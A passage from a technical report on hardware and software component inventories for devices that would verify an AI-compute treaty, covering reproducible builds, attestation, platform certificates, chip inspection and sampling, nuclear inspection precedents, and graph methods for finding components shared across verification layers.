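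The total fell in 2025. According to ERAI's *2025 Annual Report*, the largest groups that year were programmable logic, analog chips, microprocessors and memory. A network tap would probably contain at least two of these. The counts do not give a counterfeit rate, because they don't show how many chips people bought or inspected, and a lower total could mean that fewer people looked. The US Department of Energy (2025) has analysed its own incident reports of suspect and counterfeit items from January 2004 to July 2025, but these too cover only items that somebody noticed.

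#### No file to hash

A software inventory can identify a file by its hash, but a chip is a physical object. Even two genuine chips of the same type differ slightly in their electrical properties, so their measurements never match exactly. The HBOM Framework has a field called `comp_hash`, which it defines only as "an intrinsic identifier for the component", without explaining how to compute one. The example value has the format of a randomly assigned label, which an inspector couldn't use to determine whether someone had swapped the chip.

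The chip's designer could disclose a hash of the final layout file that goes to the foundry. If two part numbers had the same layout hash, they would be the same design. The hash would not prove that the foundry had used that layout for the chip on the board. Comparing layout hashes would also miss many shared design blocks, because licensors often supply a block as source code, and the design software turns it into a different layout in each chip, much as two compilers can turn one library into different machine code. To find these blocks, the inventory would need a hash of the files that the licensor delivered.

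Programmable logic is a partial exception. These chips leave the factory without a fixed function, and a configuration file later determines which circuits they contain. The device maker can hash this file and list the design blocks that went into it, much as it would for software. The chip itself still needs an ordinary hardware entry.

### Accuracy that nobody has measured

No study seems to have measured how accurate HBOMs are, as studies have for SBOMs. The January 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues covers all the main types of bills of materials, but the accuracy studies it reviews are about software. There is therefore no basis for saying what share of a tap's components a typical HBOM would list.

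The closest accuracy figures are for software that reads circuit diagrams. *SINA* (2026) describes a program that converts a picture of a diagram into a list of components and connections. The test used more than 50 diagrams of circuit boards, with over 500 components and 3,300 pins. The best detector found 98% of the components, and 94% of its detections were correct. Results for connections depended much more on the method. Recall was 97.1% with one way of locating pins and only 30.7% with another.

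General-purpose AI models did much worse in *PCBnet* (2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were around 30% accurate, even when the researchers cut out the individual components for them. Newer models have replaced all three, so the result may be out of date.

Both tests measured how well software reads a drawing. A drawing shows the parts the engineers meant to use, but the factory may have fitted a substitute if one was out of stock. The software would be useful for turning a maker's diagrams into a draft inventory, which someone would then have to check against the board.

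*Substation Bill of Materials* (Zhang et al., 2025) proposes an inventory for digital electricity substations that takes each device's vendor, model and hardware revision from an electronic nameplate stored in the device. This is convenient for a utility that trusts its equipment, but a dishonest manufacturer can put false information in the nameplate. The inventory also lists each device's firmware but not its chips.

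A treaty laboratory could measure HBOM recall for itself by buying several commercial taps, asking the makers for their HBOMs, and taking the taps apart to list every chip. If it found 60 chips on a board and the HBOM listed 54 of them, the recall for chips would be 90%. To check the entries for dies, the laboratory would have to open samples of each package. Design blocks would be even harder to check, because the laboratory may not be able to tell who designed a circuit by looking at it.

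### How deep the inventory should go

Nobody seems to have published what an HBOM costs at each level, but a list of the parts on the board is cheap to produce because the factory already needed one to assemble the device. The list reveals the maker's suppliers and much of the device's design, which is why CERT-In warns that HBOMs are highly sensitive. The main argument for stopping at this level is that inspectors can compare the entries with the board, but they would miss identical silicon sold under different brands.

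Identifying the dies costs little if the chip vendor cooperates. The vendor may not want to, since its customers could learn that an expensive chip and a cheap one contain the same die. Without the vendor's help, a laboratory has to open several samples of each chip. A treaty body might reasonably stop at this level if it believed that an error within a design block was much less likely than a problem with a particular vendor or chip.

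Design blocks probably involve the most sensitive trade secrets. The chip designer would have to check its licences, some of which may forbid it to name the licensor, and the list would show competitors how it put the chip together. A company that sells millions of chips has little reason to do this for a customer who wants a few thousand. Listing blocks also makes the inventory much longer. A board with 25 chips of 40 blocks each would add 1,000 entries, most of which have little to do with the device's security.

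For the foundry and the design software, the inventory probably needs only names. These are easy to provide and reveal fairly little, whereas process settings are among a foundry's most closely guarded secrets. So few companies run foundries or sell design software that many devices will share a supplier whatever the parties choose, and more detail would rarely change which chip they pick.

The parties could therefore set the depth of the inventory according to what each chip does. They should ask for every die and design block in any chip that creates or stores keys, generates random numbers, checks the firmware at start-up or handles the evidence. They should ask for the same detail on any chip that can read or change the processor's memory, even if its task is trivial. For the rest, the part number, revision and date code would usually be enough. If three of the 25 chips needed this level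 of detail, the list of blocks would shrink from 1,000 entries to 120.

The treaty body should ask for this information before the device maker chooses its chips. A vendor that wants the order may agree to disclose its design blocks, and if it refuses, the maker can still use a different chip.

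## Checking that a device matches its inventory

A correctly signed inventory can still be false, so an inspector who wants to rely on one must check that it matches the device on the cable. Several techniques can each check part of this match, but each requires the inspector to take something on trust.

| Technique | What a successful check shows | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | This firmware file came from this source code | The source code, the compiler, and that the device holds this file |
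| Signed build record | The holder of a key states that this source produced this file | The build service and its key |
| Secure boot | The device started only software with an approved signature | The first code to run, and whoever holds the approving key |
| Attestation | A genuine security chip signed a report with the expected hashes | The security chip, and the first code to run |
| Platform certificate | The parts that the device reports are those its maker listed | The maker, and the parts' electronic descriptions of themselves |
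| Physical examination | The opened device contains these circuits | The laboratory, and that the unopened devices are the same |

### From source code to firmware

A build is *reproducible* if independent parties who compile the same source code in the same software environment get byte-for-byte identical files. *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring such builds, describes the goal as a verifiable link between source code and its compiled output. The Reproducible Builds project (2026), which promotes the practice, wants several third parties to be able to agree on whether somebody compromised a build.

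The Prover and Verifier would each compile the tap's agreed source code in their own laboratory and compare hashes of the results. They would then use their own equipment to read the firmware from a tap's memory chip and compare it with their builds. If everything matches, the Verifier's log of its own build, which lists every file the compiler opened, also describes the firmware on the tap. The parties then have less need to watch the maker's build together, and either can repeat the test years later.

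Ordinary build tools often produce different files from the same source because they insert the current time, a folder name or a random number. Engineers have to find and remove each of these differences. Nobody can produce the maker's digital signature without the private key, so the parties would have to remove the signature before comparing the firmware.

Large projects have overcome most of these problems. About 96% of the packages in trixie, a release of Debian Linux, build reproducibly under controlled conditions, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that the project "must ship reproducible packages", and Debian's software now blocks new packages that fail a reproducibility test. A treaty could adopt the same rule for firmware updates. The laboratory could copy the approach of F-Droid, a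 catalogue of open-source Android apps. Since 2018, F-Droid has run an independent server that rebuilds published apps, compares them with the distributed files and publishes the logs (*Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, 2026).

Results are much worse when nobody has kept the details of the original build. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four public collections, using only information that an outsider could find. For packages without a signed build record, the share of completed rebuilds that matched the published file ranged from 52.9% for JavaScript to 87.4% for Rust. Many rebuilds were never completed, so only about 27% of the sampled JavaScript packages passed overall. The researchers also counted files as matching if they differed only in parts that don't run, such as documentation.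 A treaty should require identical bytes, because if harmless differences were allowed, a dishonest maker could pass off a harmful one as harmless.

The most common cause of a mismatch was a build tool or dependency whose exact version nobody had specified. In one case the original build used version 3.2.3 of the code generator Cython and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which produced different code. Solarin and colleagues also found that packages with natively compiled code, such as the C in a tap's firmware, matched far less often than those without it. But the parties would specify the tap's build tools and settings in advance, so Debian's results are probably a better guide to what they could achieve.

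#### Signed build records

Some build services sign a record of the source code they used and the file they produced. Developers call this record a provenance attestation, although it is not a report by a running device. It can help an outsider find the right source, but Solarin and colleagues found that it rarely determines whether a rebuild succeeds. On the same packages, using the records raised the share that passed by at most 3.6 percentage points, and lowered it slightly for Ruby.

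The signed record can also point to the wrong source. Some automated release systems change the code before publishing it, but the record still names the unchanged version. When the researchers followed the original build steps more closely by re-running the release process for 210 packages, they got a better result for only five.

If the Prover controls the build service, the service's signature adds almost nothing to the Prover's word, though it would make a false record hard to disown later. The parties should also hash the source files directly instead of relying on a project's version history. *No Snake Oil* (2026), a paper on verifying Python packages, cites earlier work showing that people can tamper with this history.

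Even a perfect reproducible build leaves three gaps. First, if both laboratories use the same corrupted compiler, they will produce the same corrupted firmware and the hashes will match. Using two unrelated compilers would expose some tampering, but their outputs would normally differ and need a slower comparison. Second, the source code may contain accidental or deliberate flaws. Third, the build copies the network chip's ready-made firmware, so that firmware will match regardless of what it contains.

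### What the device reports about itself

A matching file in the laboratory doesn't show what an installed tap is running, but *secure boot* restricts what the tap can run. A small program fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next program before starting it, and each program does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the device stops booting. Whoever holds the signing key can still sign firmware that contains an unlisted library.

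*Attestation* is a signed report by a device of the software it is running. *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), a draft technical standard, describes it as a way for an independent verifier to get cryptographic proof of a device's identity and other properties. It usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys. The process has four steps:

1. At start-up, the first code computes a hash of the next program, called a measurement, and sends it to the TPM before running that program.
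2. The TPM combines the measurement with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, measurement). Each later program does the same for its successor. Software can add to this value but cannot remove an entry.
3. The Verifier sends a random number. The TPM signs it together with the final value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the device from sending an old answer.
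4. The Verifier compares the final value with the one that the agreed software should produce.

The Verifier can calculate the expected value from its own reproducible build. Without such a build, the Verifier could not interpret the value, which contains no library names. For AI servers, where the Prover's code may be secret, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two parties jointly simulate a compliant start-up on protected hardware to get the expected value.

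A correct answer shows that some genuine TPM signed it, but not that the TPM is in the box in front of the inspector. A dishonest operator could pass the random number to an untouched tap elsewhere and return that tap's answer. The inspector also needs physical evidence, such as a sealed enclosure around a TPM whose key the parties recorded before installation.

The first code a device runs is a deeper problem because nothing measures it beforehand. Baker and colleagues warn that firmware attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide that it is malicious, much like compilers that conceal their own tampering. They propose opening the chip and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part for the first stage of start-up. Attestation should still catch less sophisticated tampering.

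The device must also keep running the approved firmware after answering. Baker and colleagues list several ways to confirm this, including a hardware counter that detects a swap, questions sent at random times with short deadlines, and electricity meters that confirm continuous operation. But if the on-chip layer relied on the sensor layer's meters, a fault in the meters could weaken both layers, and a search for shared libraries and chips would not find this dependency.

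Like other on-chip security features, these mechanisms have a mixed record. Apple, NVIDIA and SpaceX have all had failures in secure boot, and one expert told the RAND team that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they obtained. There has been some progress on iPhones, where publicly known methods for bypassing secure boot now work only on phones with software several years out of date. A treaty inventory should list the TPM and its firmware like any other component, since the tap and the power meter may use the same TPM model.

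### Signed lists of hardware

A *platform certificate* lists a device's parts, with their makers, models and serial numbers, and identifies that particular device's TPM. It does for hardware some of what a signed SBOM does for software. The device's maker signs the certificate at the factory, so any attempt to alter the list or attach it to another device is detectable. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that also maintains the TPM standard, defines the certificate's format.

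Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, tested this approach for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with laptops and servers from Dell, HP, Intel and others. A buyer first checks the maker's signature. Software then confirms that the TPM in the device is the one named in the certificate, scans the device's parts, and compares them with the list. If someone has replaced or removed a listed part, the software should report a mismatch.

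The tests of swapped parts were simulations. For one system, the team loaded the parts list of a different machine and then a wrong certificate, and the check correctly failed each time. For another, it changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer, and the software detected the change. Diamond and colleagues state that the project was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. The results therefore don't show what would happen if someone fitted a chip that reported the original's name and serial number.

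The guide also excludes changes to the operating system and anything that a customer cannot check electronically. The scan covers parts such as the processor, memory, drives and power supplies, which can report their identity, but it would miss a chip that does not. The certificate normally lists named parts but not dies or design blocks.

Some parts can identify themselves with cryptographic signatures, which are much harder to fake than serial numbers. Seagate's hard drives in the project held their own private keys and used them to sign a fresh challenge from the server. They also signed hashes of their firmware, which the team compared with values it had received in advance. A treaty could require the network chip to do the same, but the Verifier would then have to trust the chip's vendor to protect the keys.

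Owners sometimes have good reasons to replace a part. The standard handles this with a *delta certificate*, which records one change and refers to the original certificate. The device's owner generally issues it, which is sensible for an office laptop. For a verification device, both the Prover and the Verifier should have to sign it, because otherwise either could legitimise a substitution alone.

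The guide also allows customers to create their own certificates. The two parties could examine a tap together, write down what they found, and sign a certificate tied to its TPM, instead of relying on the factory's list. Later electronic checks would compare the tap with their joint record. This wouldn't verify the contents of the chips, but the parties would no longer have to trust the maker for the rest of the list.

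### Four steps for every level of the device

These techniques are part of a larger task. In an appendix on securing verification equipment, Baker and colleagues list four steps: disclosing each design, confirming that the device uses it, testing it for vulnerabilities, and repairing the vulnerabilities or working around them. The parties need to take all four steps at every level, from application to hardware.

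A component inventory helps mainly with the first two steps. The options for disclosure are much the same at every level: use open-source parts, publish private designs, choose a designer and factory that the Verifier trusts, or disclose the design in a way that protects its secrets. Testing can combine ordinary test cases, attacks by hired experts, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification. Authentication and repair differ more from level to level.

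| Level | How to confirm that the design is authentic | How to deal with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Application, operating system, hypervisor | Secure boot and a trustworthy compiler | Patch the software or cancel compromised keys |
| Firmware | The software methods above and the hardware methods below | The software or hardware remedies, depending on whether anyone can update the firmware |
| Hardware | Remove and scan the layers of sampled chips and check the circuits, or oversee manufacturing | Stop using the hardware, cancel its keys, or rely on other verification methods |

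The operating system looks like the largest obstacle, since Linux has millions of lines of code and researchers found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. But a tap doesn't need most of that code. Baker and colleagues suggest a specialised operating system with far fewer functions, perhaps small enough to prove correct. They cite seL4, published in 2009, as the first general-purpose operating system with a formally proved implementation. A smaller system would also have fewer inventory entries to check and fewer chances of an overlap with another layer.

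Hardware is harder to check when the Verifier also distrusts the designer. The Verifier must then check both that the chip matches the disclosed design and that the design has no backdoor. Repeating the design process would be the hardware equivalent of a reproducible build, but Baker and colleagues note that the design software may give a different result each time. It would also take a lot of computing power, since a single modern chip design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

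Baker and colleagues expect full-scale security of this kind to be slow and costly, and most necessary when the Prover operates hardware from suppliers that the Verifier distrusts. The on-chip layer fits this description well. For taps and meters, the Verifier could buy from suppliers it trusts and focus on confirming that nobody tampered with the devices afterwards. The Prover would also want to examine them, since the Verifier could have hidden a spying function in them.

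### Opening the devices

The least destructive physical check is to photograph the circuit board and compare it with the HBOM. X-rays can show what the photograph misses, such as a chip beneath another chip, wiring inside the board, or two dies in a package that should contain one. Ordinary X-ray machines can't show the individual transistors of a modern chip.

Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so if the back of a die is exposed, an infrared camera can photograph the circuits through it without destroying the chip. The image is too coarse to show the smallest modern features, but it can show how the large blocks are arranged. This is enough to detect a completely different die in a genuine-looking package, and perhaps an added block, but not a few altered transistors.

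For those, a laboratory has to remove the chip's layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues divide the analysis into two comparisons. The scanned layers should match the designer's disclosed layout, and the circuit that software extracts from that layout should match the disclosed circuit design. The semiconductor industry already uses such methods to investigate failures and patent disputes.

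A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so scanning one could take a long time. Baker and colleagues point out that a laboratory could save time by stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer, or by scanning only the security circuits. The first method destroys many more chips, and the second leaves the rest of the silicon unchecked.

Even a scan of every layer may miss tampering. Philippe and d’Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that an attacker can manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor, for instance by changing the material but not the visible shape. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, citing research suggesting that a targeted scan may detect even some very subtle tampering.

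Scans might also reveal shared components that no maker disclosed. If a chip from the tap and one from the meter contain the same memory circuit, supplied as a finished layout, the images of that circuit should match even if nobody can say who designed it. Scans would miss many of the blocks that licensors deliver as source code, as would a comparison of layout hashes.

#### How many to open

A laboratory that strips a chip destroys it, so the parties can open only a sample of their devices. Suppose that there are *N* devices, that someone has altered *d* of them, and that the laboratory opens *n* chosen at random. The chance of opening at least one altered device is:

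P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered device. If 10 of 200 taps are altered and the parties open 30, C(190, 30) / C(200, 30) is about 0.19, so P is about 0.81. The parties would have to open 51 taps for P to exceed 0.95.

The chance of catching a cheater depends heavily on how many devices the cheater needs to alter. With the same sample of 30, the chance is 15% for one altered tap, 56% for five and 97% for 20. If each tap covers 500 AI chips, hiding a training run on 5,000 chips would require altering 10 taps. Before choosing a sample size, the parties should work out how many taps a cheater would need to alter, because one who needs only one or two would usually escape detection.

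The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered device it opens. If it recognises each one only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 0.81 to about 0.55. If its method can't detect a certain kind of alteration at all, the chance is zero however many devices it opens. The laboratory would find a backdoor in the chip's original design only by examining that design, because all 200 taps would have the backdoor and would look exactly alike.

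The formula also assumes that the choice is random, that *N* includes every device, and that nobody can swap a tap between the draw and the examination. To choose fairly, each party could pick a secret number, publish its hash, and reveal the number only after seeing the other's hash. The two numbers together would determine the sample, so neither party could predict the result or change its number after publishing the hash. The chosen taps would need seals or guards from both sides until the laboratory opened them.

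The parties could sample the taps before installation, when they contain no secrets, but would then miss any later tampering. If they sample taps that have been in use, the Prover may object that a tap's memory still contains data about its AI systems. Repeated draws help if the Prover accepts them. If 10 altered taps remained in service and clean ones replaced those opened, two separate draws of 30 would raise the chance of detection to about 0.96.

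### Lessons from nuclear inspection equipment

Nuclear arms control researchers have studied this conflict between secrecy and inspection for decades. An inspector can check whether a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal the weapon's design. An *information barrier* is meant to prevent this. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)*, a paper on one such system, says that the barrier "only allows non-sensitive information to be revealed to the operators" and that it also ensures this information is accurate. Typically the inspector sees only a pass or a fail.

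In a warhead inspection, the host owns the warhead and *certifies* that the measuring device cannot leak secrets. The inspecting party *authenticates* the device, confirming that its result reflects a real measurement and that it has no hidden switch the host could use. A network tap would need both checks, with the Prover as host and the Verifier as inspecting party.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) observes that information barriers shift the problem of trust to software and electronics, which someone must then examine for backdoors. Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that nearly thirty years of work had not produced a widely accepted system. No system had satisfied both the host, who would have to allow the device near its secrets, and the inspector,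 who might need direct access to the same device afterwards.

Their comparison of earlier prototypes also gives a small example of what component inventories can reveal. There are two main ways to recognise a warhead. One checks for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, and the other compares the object with a trusted reference item. A US prototype of the first kind, AMS/IB, and one of the second, TRIS, both ran the operating system ROM-DOS 6.22, so an inspector who used both to cross-check a result would have relied on the same operating system each time.

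#### A detector with a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser built a detector simple enough to examine almost completely. It uses an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s. The computer's MOS 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502's silicon and reconstructed its full circuit, and others have built a working replica from separate transistors. The detector's software is about 4,000 bytes long, or about two printed pages.

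The device compares an object with a reference item, or template. Two added circuit cards power a standard radiation detector and turn each gamma ray into a number. The Apple sorts about 262,000 of these into 256 energy channels, merges the channels into 12 groups, and calculates:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the count for the tested object in group i, Tᵢ is the count for the template, and the sum covers all 12 groups. A small result means the two objects are similar. The researchers set the limit at 100 for their test, but treaty parties would have to negotiate it.

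The test used cobalt-60 as the valid item and the same cobalt plus a weak caesium-137 source as the invalid one. Across 150 measurements of each, the two sets of results were clearly separate. At the radiation levels expected in an inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes. The test showed that the old processor can distinguish valid items from invalid ones. It did not show that the device can withstand a state's attempts to cheat, because it involved no actual warhead and nobody tried to cheat.

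One reason to trust the processor is its age, since nobody making chips more than forty years ago could have planned a backdoor for a device that didn't exist yet. But a host could put a modern chip in an old package, so Kütt and Glaser planned to compare the silicon with the known circuit, for example by X-ray microscopy, or to confirm the parts' age. The two added cards contain newer parts, including a ready-made power module and a converter chip. A full inventory would have to cover those and the Apple's other chips.

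This approach would suit some AI verification devices better than others. The detector needs about 50 microseconds to process each event, which limits it to 20,000 events a second. A power meter could work within that limit, although modern digital signatures would be slow on such a processor. A network tap must handle billions of bits a second and needs modern chips, so its inventory will always be harder to check.

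Other researchers have tried to remove the processor. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built a proof-of-concept device from separate analog components. It counts neutrons only in chosen energy ranges. Philippe and d'Errico went further with a passive sensor that doesn't rely on trusted electronics. Inspectors currently have no treaty under which they could try such devices. New START has expired, and *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that no nuclear arms control agreement is in force.

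## Joining the inventories to find shared components

Once the parties have checked each device's inventory, someone has to search all the inventories for components that occur in more than one verification layer. For now, we assume that one analyst trusted by both parties can read every inventory in full.

The closest precedent comes from cloud computing. Companies keep copies of important data on several servers, but the copies don't help much if every server depends on the same network switch or software library. Zhai (2015), in *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*, describes INDaaS, which looks for such dependencies before anything fails. Programs on each server record its network routes, hardware and software packages in a common format. A central program then joins the records into a graph and lists the components, or small groups of components,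 whose failure would stop the whole service. Zhai cites Google's estimate that close to 37% of failures in its storage system were correlated.

### From separate lists to one graph

A treaty analyst could follow much the same procedure:

1. Normalise the names. Convert all the inventories to one format, remove differences in capitals, punctuation and file paths, and replace known aliases with one agreed name.
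2. Match the entries. Treat two entries as the same component if they share a hash or a component identifier. Compare the rest by name, producer and version, and have a person check the doubtful pairs.
3. Expand every entry. Add the contents and dependencies of each package, module and chip from its own inventory, and continue until every branch ends in a component that needs nothing else or in a marked gap.
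4. Merge the graphs. Give each distinct component one node, and draw an arrow from it to everything it contains or needs.
5. Start at each device, follow every arrow, and label each component along the way with the device's name. List the components that have labels from two or more devices.

Let S(c) be the set of devices from which a path of arrows leads to component c. The component is shared if S(c) contains at least two devices. A computer can find S(c) quickly even for a very large graph. Tate, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bills of Materials*, point out that software inventories tend to contain loops, so the program must record which components it has already visited. The analyst should also group the devices by layer, because two taps of the same model will share nearly everything, but this matters much less than a single library that both a tap and a power sensor depend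 on.

The analyst should keep the original names and a record of every change. Prado and colleagues did this when they compared SBOM generators, so they could later trace why two entries had differed. Yu and colleagues' tool matches names in a sensible order. It looks first for the same name regardless of capitals, then for the same name after normalisation, then for whole words in common, and finally for similar spelling. A treaty analyst could record which test produced each match, because a match on spelling alone deserves more suspicion.

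Expansion produces new names, so the analyst has to keep matching until every available inventory has been opened. Makers also differ in what they include in their lists. Tate and colleagues give the example of a consumer product that contains a Raspberry Pi, a small ready-made computer. The product's HBOM might list all the Pi's parts or just refer to a separate HBOM for the Pi. If the tap's maker did one and the sensor's maker did the other, the analyst would see the common parts only after expansion.

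A dependency graph may include every component but still lack some of the arrows between them. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) describes a file-sharing program in which one module uses Google's Guava library without declaring it. The module works because another module brings in Guava. A search that starts from the whole device will still find Guava through the second module, but the graph won't show that the first module also relies on it. Rasheed and colleagues built a prototype that adds missing arrows by reading compiled Java code. It finds direct references but not those that a program works out while running.

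The analyst must also decide what counts as one component. In Zhai's sample data, two servers have the same model of Intel processor, but each processor's entry begins with the name of its server, so the entries never match. This is reasonable in a search for individual parts that might wear out. A treaty body is more worried about a flaw in the design, which would affect every processor of that model. Its graph should therefore have one node for each physical part and one for each design.

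The physical nodes are still useful. In one of Zhai's tests, a storage service ran on two virtual machines so that one could take over from the other, but the cloud's management software had put both on the same server. Something similar could happen if the tap and sensor layers sent their data to separate analysis programs on one computer.

The open-source program GUAC already gathers SBOMs and related records into one graph. Google, Purdue University and the company Kusari started it, and *GUAC 1.0 is Now Available* (Patel, Lum and Torres-Arias, 2025) announced its first stable release. OpenSSF's *Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition* lists finding the most used critical components among GUAC's purposes, which is close to what a treaty analyst needs. GUAC is for software, so the analyst would probably have to add node types for chips, design blocks and signing keys.

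### Three devices with hidden overlaps

In an invented example with one device from each technical layer, the security processor on an AI chip contains a cryptographic library (L) and a design block that generates random numbers (R). The network tap contains L and a secure element (E), a small chip that stores signing keys. The power sensor contains the same model of secure element and a vendor package (V), which is ready-made software for recording and sending measurements.

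In the top-level lists, L and E each appear in two devices. No component appears in all three, and the security processor and the power sensor seem to share none.

The analyst then asks for the inventories of V and E. The first reveals that V contains a copy of L. The second reveals that the designer of E licensed R for its random numbers. The merged graph has these arrows:

```
security processor  ->  L, R
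network tap         ->  L, E
power sensor        ->  V, E
V                   ->  L
E                   ->  R
```

| Component | Security processor | Network tap | Power sensor | Devices, top-level lists | Devices, after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Listed | Listed | Inside V | 2 | 3 |
| R | Listed | Inside E | Inside E | 1 | 3 |
| E | Absent | Listed | Listed | 2 | 2 |
| V | Absent | Absent | Listed | 1 | 1 |

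All three devices depend on both L and R. R is more surprising because it appeared in only one of the original lists, so comparing those lists gave no reason to check whether other devices used it. The processor and the sensor, which looked unrelated, share both components.

The device makers may have been honest. The makers of the tap and the sensor bought E as a finished chip and had no reason to know where its designer got the random number circuit. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) describes the same problem in cloud services. An application's owner stores data with two providers for safety, but both rent their network connections from the same third company. The owner can't see this because the providers' contracts are private.

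If the vendor of V refused to open its package, the analyst could not call the sensor independent of the other devices. The correct result for L would be "shared by at least two, unknown for the third". Every comparison therefore needs three answers: shared, not shared and unknown. Whether a fault in L or R could defeat all three layers depends on what each device uses that component for.

### One component with several names

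In the example, everyone calls the library L, but names in real inventories are less consistent. The JavaScript examples below come from Prado and colleagues, the Log4j example from Rasheed and colleagues, and the chip and company names from Tate and colleagues.

| Problem | Entries that an analyst should connect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | `react-dom` and `@hot-loader/react-dom` | Check which package the project really installed |
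| Path prefix | `vendor/http-deceiver` and `http-deceiver` | Remove the folder name |
| Version string | `11.1.16_graphql@16.14.2` and `11.1.16` | Remove the note about the other package |
| Fork | Apache's `log4j-api` 2.10.0 and another supplier's `log4j-api` 2.6.3-CUSTOM | Link the modified copy to the original |
| Part number | AD7579 and AD7579JN | Treat the shorter number as a family of chips |
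| Company name | MSFT, Microsoft and Microsoft Corporation | Keep a list of equivalent names |

The project asked for `react-dom`, an alias that installed `@hot-loader/react-dom`. Two of the three generators reported the alias, and the third reported the real name. Because another package is actually named `react-dom`, an analyst could match the alias to the wrong component and miss the right one.

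Component identifiers should prevent such confusion. According to *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025), newer tools prefer Package-URLs to CPE names because software can generate them automatically from the package's name and the collection it came from. But *SBOMproof* (2025) found that several tools produced substantially different Package-URLs for the same Debian software, with only a minor overlap between two of the tools.

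Package-URLs also usually contain the version, so an exact comparison fails to match different releases of the same library. Tate and colleagues compared SBOMs for two consecutive releases of Thingsboard, a program for managing connected devices. The lists had 201 component names in common but only 12 Package-URLs. An analyst should first compare Package-URLs without the version and then record how far apart the versions are.

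Forks are harder to match because someone has deliberately changed the component's identity. Rasheed and colleagues took a Java application that contained the modified Log4j copy and gave its SBOM to four vulnerability scanners. None connected the copy with the known flaws in the original. After the researchers added a note saying which component the copy came from, three scanners found the flaws when the SBOM was in SPDX format, but none did when it was in CycloneDX. Both formats can record a copy's origin, but the analyst must also check that the matching software reads that field.

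The version number would not have helped either, because the copy had a lower number than the release it came from. Rasheed and colleagues expect such copies to become more common because AI code generators often write a library's code directly into a program instead of adding the library as a dependency.

#### Similar spelling

An analyst can search for names with similar spelling, but this produces many false matches. A search across the two Thingsboard releases gave 887 possible pairs. When Tate and colleagues also required both components in a pair to occupy the same place in the dependency graph, only seven pairs remained. Most of these were plausible updates or replacements, such as `bcprov-jdk15on` and `bcprov-jdk18on`.

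The same method worked well on hardware. Tate and colleagues compared HBOMs for two units of one product and reduced 743 possible pairs to 21. These included pairs with typing errors, such as an S in place of a 5, and pairs whose part numbers gave different amounts of detail. The comparison also revealed an unexpected extra circuit board in one unit.

The method depends on both lists describing nearly the same product. In the three-device example, L lies directly under the tap but inside V in the sensor, so its position doesn't help match the two entries. A treaty body should use the method to check whether two taps of the same model are alike. To compare a tap with a sensor, it would have to rely on identifiers, code analysis and slow manual review.

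#### Missing and changing company names

Different components can also have the same name. Wang and colleagues found that about 20% to 22% of the packages in cdxgen's inventories shared a name with another package in the same inventory. The producer's name would distinguish many of these packages, but common generators leave that field empty.

When the field does contain a name, the analyst still needs a table that links trading names, subsidiaries and merged companies to a legal entity and its owner. Many companies have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used in financial reporting, which could serve as the key. A parent company and its subsidiary have separate codes, so the table should record both. If it recorded only the parent, the analyst could not distinguish two products from one factory from two products made in unrelated factories with the same owner.

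### The same source code with different hashes

Comparing hashes misses a library that each maker compiles for itself. Suppose the makers of the three devices all start with the same source code for L. The security processor's maker compiles it to be as small as possible. The tap's maker compiles it for a different type of processor and optimizes for speed. The vendor of V links L statically, so there is no separate file to hash.

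The inventories would then contain two unrelated hashes for L and a third for the whole of V. But a mistake in how the source code checks signatures would probably be in all three devices.

Hashes work best for files that a supplier distributes in finished form. The analyst should hash them all, including the ready-made firmware in network chips.

For code that each maker compiles, the parties can hash the source files, as wolfSSL's inventory script does. If only the finished programs are available, a laboratory can compile the suspected library for each processor and compare its functions with those in the devices.

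Tate and colleagues recommend looking at names and hashes together. If two files have the same name but different hashes, they may be different versions, different builds or unrelated packages. If they have the same hash but different names, someone has renamed a file, which may be innocent, but an analyst should ask why.

### How omissions hide overlaps

So far, every component has appeared in some inventory under some name. Real inventories also leave components out. Let *r* be the probability that an inventory lists a component that is really there, and suppose that omissions in different inventories are independent. If three devices contain the component, the probability that exactly *k* of the three inventories list it is:

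P(k) = C(3, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(3 − k)

For all three, this is simply *r*³.

| Recall of each inventory | Listed in all three | In exactly two | In only one | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
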